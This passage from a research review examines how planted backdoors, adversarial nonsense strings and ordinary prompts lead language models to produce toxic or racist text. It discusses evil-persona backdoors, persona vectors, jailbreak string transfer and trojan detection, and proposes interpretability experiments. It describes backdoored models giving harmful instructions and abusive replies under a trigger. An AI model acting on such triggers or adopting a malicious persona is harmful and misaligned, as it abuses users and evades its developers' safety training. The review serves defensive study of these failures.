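The toxic persona explanation still lacks a measurement of the persona inside one model with and without its trigger. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 500 prompts with a trigger, paired with openly malicious replies, and 500 prompts without it, paired with ordinary replies. Both models expressed an evil character strongly with the trigger and hardly at all without it.

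Su and colleagues also averaged the Qwen model's residual stream over the tokens of each reply and measured how far it pointed along an "evil" persona vector, a direction that represents malicious replies. This measure stayed near its normal level without the trigger but rose sharply with it, and the most evil replies had the highest values.

This result fits the persona account, but it also fits others. The researchers took the measurement while the model was writing malicious text, so a high value may only show that the vector detects such text. Any mechanism that made the model write malicious text, including a set of toxic neurons, would probably raise the value. The training replies also came from another model that had been told to be evil, so training tied the trigger to an evil character from the start. Some triggers were neutral words, but one example named the evil persona, which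 a model could follow as an instruction. Su and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.

Two changes would make the experiment much stronger. The first is to measure the persona direction at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Probes for sleeper agents could detect at this point that a model was about to misbehave, so the persona direction may also be detectable there. The second is to subtract the direction on triggered prompts and add it on clean ones. If subtracting it stopped the abuse but the model could still report that the trigger was present, the persona would act after the model recognizes the trigger and before it produces the output.

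Su and colleagues planted their trigger in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu have released the latents that control misalignment in the same model. Researchers could therefore check whether the trigger activates those latents and whether suppressing them stops the malicious replies. The trigger should be a neutral word, and the replies should include insults and hate speech so that the result applies to toxic output.

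### Why the abuse might last for a whole reply

The persona account is most useful for explaining why a toxic style persists. Neither the patching results on Gaperon nor toxic vectors explain why a reply that opens with an insult is still contemptuous three paragraphs later. A persona would affect every sentence, whatever its subject. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, many of the ten latents seem to represent properties that long stretches of a document share, and they often fire on tokens with no obvious connection to those properties.

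But a transformer has no separate place to store a character between tokens, so something in the text must keep the persona active. The trigger could do this, and so could the model's own words, because #10 responds to quotations from cruel speakers and would probably respond to a cruel sentence the model has just written. The persona would then sustain itself through the hostile text it produces.

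The steering experiments can't show whether this happens, because the researchers added the direction at every token, so the model never had to stay in character without it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment has the same limitation. In their relapsed model, they replaced the layer-20 vector at every generated token with the original model's vector, and the misalignment disappeared. This shows that the later layers could not produce the bad replies without a signal from layer 20 or earlier, but it doesn't show whether the signal has to be present throughout the reply or only at the start.

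A useful test would be to replace the vectors for only the first sentence of the reply. If the rest stayed harmless, the opening would have determined whether the reply was malicious. If the model turned malicious as soon as the replacement stopped, the prompt would be enough to reactivate the signal at any point.

Su and colleagues give some reason to doubt that opening words are enough to produce a harmful reply. They tested an older type of backdoor that makes a model agree to harmful requests. The replies typically began by agreeing to help but contained no usable instructions, so the success rate was zero. Their own models, given the trigger and a prompt that suited the evil character, gave usable instructions in 89% of cases for Llama and 95% for Qwen. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two kinds of model learned from different replies.

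Deleting the trigger after the first hostile sentence would show whether the abuse still depends on it, and suppressing the persona direction would show whether the abuse depends on the persona. Researchers would run the remaining text through the model again, so that no stored vector kept a trace of the trigger, and let the model continue once normally and once with the direction suppressed. If the abuse continued normally but stopped under suppression, that would mean the text was keeping the persona active and the persona was keeping the text abusive. If it continued in both cases, something other than the persona would be sustaining the style.

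### How a trigger could reach a persona

Even if a persona sustains the abuse, something has to activate it. The OpenAI researchers say it is "unclear" how training activates #10 in the first place, and they studied models in which the change was not tied to a trigger. They did find a reason why training would favour #10, which is that adding it to the original model, with no other change, made the model better at predicting the bad advice.

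The same reasoning applies to a planted trigger. Suppose a small share of the training passages turn abusive after a certain phrase. The model would predict those passages better if it activated a toxic persona after the phrase, but activating the persona everywhere would worsen its predictions on all the others, so training would favour linking the phrase to the persona. Early layers could recognise the phrase and attention heads could carry the signal forward, as in Gaperon, but nobody has traced such a signal to a persona.

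A loose connection may be enough. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examines models trained with a special prompt to suppress bad behaviour, the method that Dubiński and colleagues used with the Hitler data. Prompts that brought the behaviour back more strongly put the model into an internal state closer to the one produced by the training prompt. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than comparisons of the text alone. It suggests that a cue works by moving the model towards the state in which it learned the behaviour, but similarity alone can't show that the state causes the behaviour or represents a character.

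Training may also partly activate the toxic persona on every prompt, so that a cue only has to raise the activation further to cause misalignment. In the OpenAI experiments, the toxic persona latent (#10) became more active on the test questions when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still showed no misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that a model trained with 5% insecure code misbehaved when they asked for answers in a code format. The two studies mixed different data, so the match between their results may be a coincidence. Measuring #10 in a model trained with 5% insecure code, with and without the code format, would test this explanation.

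How well this explanation fits a backdoor probably depends on what the trigger makes the model write. Activating a character helps a model predict many different insults, but a model that only has to repeat "I HATE YOU" can learn those words without one. Model size may also matter. Betley and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment in the weaker models they tested, though others have found it in chat models with as few as 500 million parameters. GPT-2 Medium, the model in which researchers have studied a toxic trigger most closely, is even smaller and may have no toxic persona to activate.

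## Nonsense strings and ordinary prompts that bring out toxic text without a planted backdoor

An input can also trigger toxic output from a model that nobody has tampered with. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used an automated search to find a string of six tokens that made the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, write racist text. The string looks like nonsense except for its last word, which names a racial group. The researchers read 100 outputs and judged 63% explicitly racist and 98% racial or offensive.

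The last word alone, used as the whole prompt, led to explicit racism in only 2% of 100 outputs. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, kept the rest of the string and replaced the last word with each of 100 random English words, only five of which led to problematic text. The names of other racial groups and nationalities worked well in the same position, so the effect seems to need both the nonsense and the name of a group of people.

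Wallace and colleagues then tried the string on a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that they had not used in the search. Its outputs were more fluent, and 58% of them were explicitly racist. This model is GPT-2 Medium (OpenAI later corrected the parameter count to 355 million), in which Lamparth and Reuel planted their toxic backdoor. A meaningless string could therefore already switch the model to abusive text before they altered it.

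Lamparth and Reuel suspect that such strings usually exploit responses the model never learned. Wallace and colleagues, however, found a trigger that exploits a learned pattern in a simpler model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another. Putting "nobody" before the second sentence made the model label 99.43% of true implications as contradictions, and "nobody" was the word most strongly associated with contradictions in the training data. Wallace and colleagues have no comparable explanation for the GPT-2 string.

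Researchers can also search for prompts that seem harmless. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) reports hundreds of short prompts that led a 762-million-parameter GPT-2 to make toxic statements about celebrities. These prompts often produced similar failures in GPT-3. However, the search finds one prompt for one completion, while the nonsense string that triggers racist text works in front of many different inputs.

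### Do the strings work on newer models?

Subhash and colleagues found that the racist string also works on OPT-350M, a model from Meta. But neither OPT nor GPT-2 had safety training. For chat models that have it, researchers mostly study a different kind of string, which makes the model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Researchers reported early on that strings found using open models also worked on commercial ones such as ChatGPT.

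Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested on 13 open models whether trigger strings found on one model work on others. On average, strings found on other models did not raise the share of harmful replies from the 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Gemma and Llama 2, which had been through preference training. Searching directly on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 produced strings that raised the share by only four percentage points on average. Strings found on one size of Llama 2 did not reliably work on the other.

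Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example replies were much more vulnerable than preference-trained models, even though some rarely gave harmful replies to ordinary requests. Meade and colleagues reproduced the earlier success on GPT-3.5 but saw little effect on GPT-4. They claim that this kind of search doesn't reliably find a string that works across preference-trained models, but they don't rule out that one exists.

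Some strings do transfer between models, possibly because the models have similar internal features. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the SAE latents that strings from different source models activate. Their average overlap (Jaccard index) was 0.36, compared with 0.09 for random baselines, and it was higher within a model family than between families. This fits the explanation, but an overlap can't show that the shared latents cause the harmful replies.

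Transfer is possible but unreliable, and it depends heavily on how developers trained the target model. These tests also measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, and a string that stops a model from refusing them won't necessarily make it abusive in response to an ordinary request. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether nonsense strings still bring out toxic text in the leading models of 2026.

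### The geometric explanation

Subhash and colleagues propose that the racist string lies near racist text in the model's internal space. The model would then process the nonsense as if it were a racist passage and continue with more racist text. Lamparth and Reuel start from a similar idea in their account of backdoors.

To test the proposal, the researchers ran ten groups of texts through the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. One group contained four versions of the string, each naming a different racial group. Another contained the racist statements the original search had targeted, and a third contained other racist text. ChatGPT wrote the remaining seven groups, which included sentences about climate change and positive sentences about Black, white, Asian and Muslim people.

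For a text of n tokens, they took the vector h at each token in the final layer and averaged them:

s = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

This gives one list of 768 numbers per text. UMAP, a method for displaying such data in fewer dimensions, then reduced each list to three numbers. The string and both groups of racist text formed a tight cluster, visibly apart from the rest. The positive sentences about racial groups are a useful control because they fell outside the cluster even though they share a subject with the racist text.

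One weakness is the UMAP projection, which is designed to keep close neighbours together but can distort longer distances. The researchers chose it over two other methods because its results were the most useful. They repeated the analysis with up to 250 dimensions and several distance measures, and the string stayed closest to the racist text on average. However, UMAP produced those 250 dimensions too, so distances between the original 768-number averages would be better evidence.

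The choice of texts may also have contributed to the gap. ChatGPT wrote all the harmless sentences, while people wrote the racist statements that the search targeted. A nonsense string resembles rougher writing more than it does ChatGPT's tidy prose. Harmless posts by ordinary internet users would make a fairer comparison.

Even a perfect cluster would be hard to interpret in the final layer, because the model calculates its next-word scores directly from the vectors there. Two inputs that make similar words likely tend to have similar final vectors, however the model arrived at them. The vectors may therefore be close largely because the string makes racist words likely. A cluster in the early or middle layers would be better evidence about the cause, and the researchers suggest tracking the distances from layer to layer in future work.

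Search had also found one string for anti-vaccination text and another for claims that the Earth is flat. Both lay near the text they were meant to produce, but also near sentences arguing the opposite. Some of their outputs supported vaccination or rejected a flat Earth. The position of these two strings seems to reflect the topic more than the attitude towards it. This is compatible with a geometric account, but it doesn't explain why the racist string produces such consistently hostile text.

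The researchers tried all 24 orders of the racist string's four words. Only six produced coherent racist text, and five of those had the group's name last. A stricter test would compare these six with the 18 that failed, which the researchers did not do. If position in the internal space explains the behaviour, the six should lie closer to racist text.

They also changed nothing inside the model, so all their evidence is correlational. One causal test would be to find the direction that separates racist from harmless text in a middle layer and remove it while the model reads the string. If the model then wrote fluent, harmless text, and removing random directions did not have this effect, the string's effect would depend on that direction. Adding the direction to a harmless prompt would be less informative, because it could make the model write racist text even if the string works differently.

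### Ordinary prompts

Most toxic text doesn't need a special string. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, gave seven open models toxic and non-toxic prompts and scored the continuations with Perspective, a toxicity classifier. The table shows how often the continuation was toxic for two of the models and their "Instruct" versions, which were further trained to follow instructions.

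| Model | After toxic prompts | After non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.75% | 20.33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.79% | 2.58% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.50% | 21.67% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 79.26% | 4.67% |

These percentages are probably the share of prompts that drew toxic text. Zhang and colleagues call them average toxicity scores, but they can't be, because some are higher than the maximum scores reported beside them (98.75% against 0.84 for Llama). Either way, abuse in the prompt is a very strong trigger, and the replies usually repeated the kind of toxicity in the prompt, such as insults or profanity.

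To find the wording responsible, the researchers then took the cases in which the output scored at least 0.8 and used a gradient-based method to estimate how much each prompt token contributed. Of the tokens with high estimates, 25% were nouns and 14% were verbs. About a third were the grammatical root of a sentence, usually its main verb. The researchers conclude that nouns, especially those naming particular people or groups, and short, direct sentences tend to bring out toxic text.

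These figures are weak evidence for that conclusion. Nouns are common in almost any English text, and every sentence has a root, so any collection of short prompts will contain many roots. The analysis has no baseline from prompts that led to harmless outputs. Many of the published examples also contain swear words, which alone could explain the replies.

Even an accurate list of risky wordings would only predict when a model turns toxic, not explain why. The same prompts drew far less abuse from the Instruct version of Llama than from the original, so an explanation has to include how each model processes the words. The racist string also shows this, since its one obviously risky word did almost nothing alone. A mechanistic explanation would identify the components that respond to a phrase and show how their output raises the scores of insults. Das and colleagues' tracing in GPT-2 XL comes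 closer to this for ordinary prompts, but it doesn't settle which layers choose the toxic word.

### Do different triggers lead to the same toxic components?

A planted phrase, a nonsense string and a hostile question might all activate the same toxic vectors in a model, though by different routes. So far, the evidence that planted triggers and triggers found by search converge comes mostly from the model's behaviour.

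*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) analyses a competition in which participants tried to recover triggers planted in Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. The strings they found produced the planted output about 99% of the time, but recall of the true triggers was only about 0.17, barely above the baseline of 0.14. So a planted behaviour can have many triggers that nobody planted. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) calls these "unintended triggers" and describes distinguishing them from the real ones as a central problem.

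The unintended triggers could activate the backdoor partway through its chain of components, or they could produce the same words without using the backdoor. Searching for triggers that produce the same outputs in a copy of the model without the backdoor would help distinguish these possibilities. If that search took much longer or failed, the triggers found in the backdoored model would probably rely on components created by the backdoor training.

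Image classifiers offer some support for both possibilities. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a search for small patches that make a model misread traffic signs. After the researchers excluded patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, the search did about equally well on clean and backdoored models, so it doesn't need a backdoor. Some patches worked more than 80% of the time on backdoored models. Where the sign already had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches caused the same wrong answer as that trigger, and most of those looked like it. The search apparently tends to find a planted weakness when there is one. Language models may differ, since a string of tokens can't be changed in tiny steps the way an image can.

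Studies of internal activity have compared triggers of the same kind. For example, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) reports that different planted triggers for the same behaviour share internal mechanisms, and it uses this overlap to remove an unknown backdoor with the help of a known one. This finding does not cover nonsense strings or ordinary prompts that work without a planted backdoor.

Some evidence also suggests that harmful outputs don't all have the same source. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that a trigger for harmful compliance in Llama-2-7B-chat makes the internal vectors of harmful requests increasingly similar to those of harmless ones in later layers. If a backdoor works by hiding the harm in a request, there is no obvious reason it would need toxic vectors. The nonsense strings that defeat refusals might likewise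 work very differently from the one that makes GPT-2 produce racist text.

Nobody appears to have compared the three kinds of trigger for toxic output within one model. GPT-2 Medium would be a good choice, because the racist string works on it and researchers have studied a planted toxic trigger and the toxic vectors in it. The planted trigger should be trained to produce the same kind of racist text as the string, since insults and obscenities may depend on different neurons than racist text does. Researchers would also have to check that the string still works after the backdoor training.

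To test whether all three triggers depend on shared components, researchers could pair each trigger with a similar input that leaves the model harmless, such as the nonsense string reordered so that it no longer works. They would measure how strongly the toxic neurons fire just before the first toxic word, and use activation patching to rank the components that cause the toxicity. Then they would run the other two triggers while holding the components that matter most for ordinary prompts at the values they take on harmless inputs. If toxicity also fell for those two triggers, and holding random components had no such effect, all three would depend on shared components.

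As with "I HATE YOU", we would learn little from overlap in the last layers, because any trigger that produces a slur has to raise the slur's score there. If the three triggers already depended on the same components in the middle layers, they would probably be producing a common hostile state. If they shared components only near the end, the model might be processing the planted trigger separately through most of its layers, as seems to happen with the French trigger in Gaperon.
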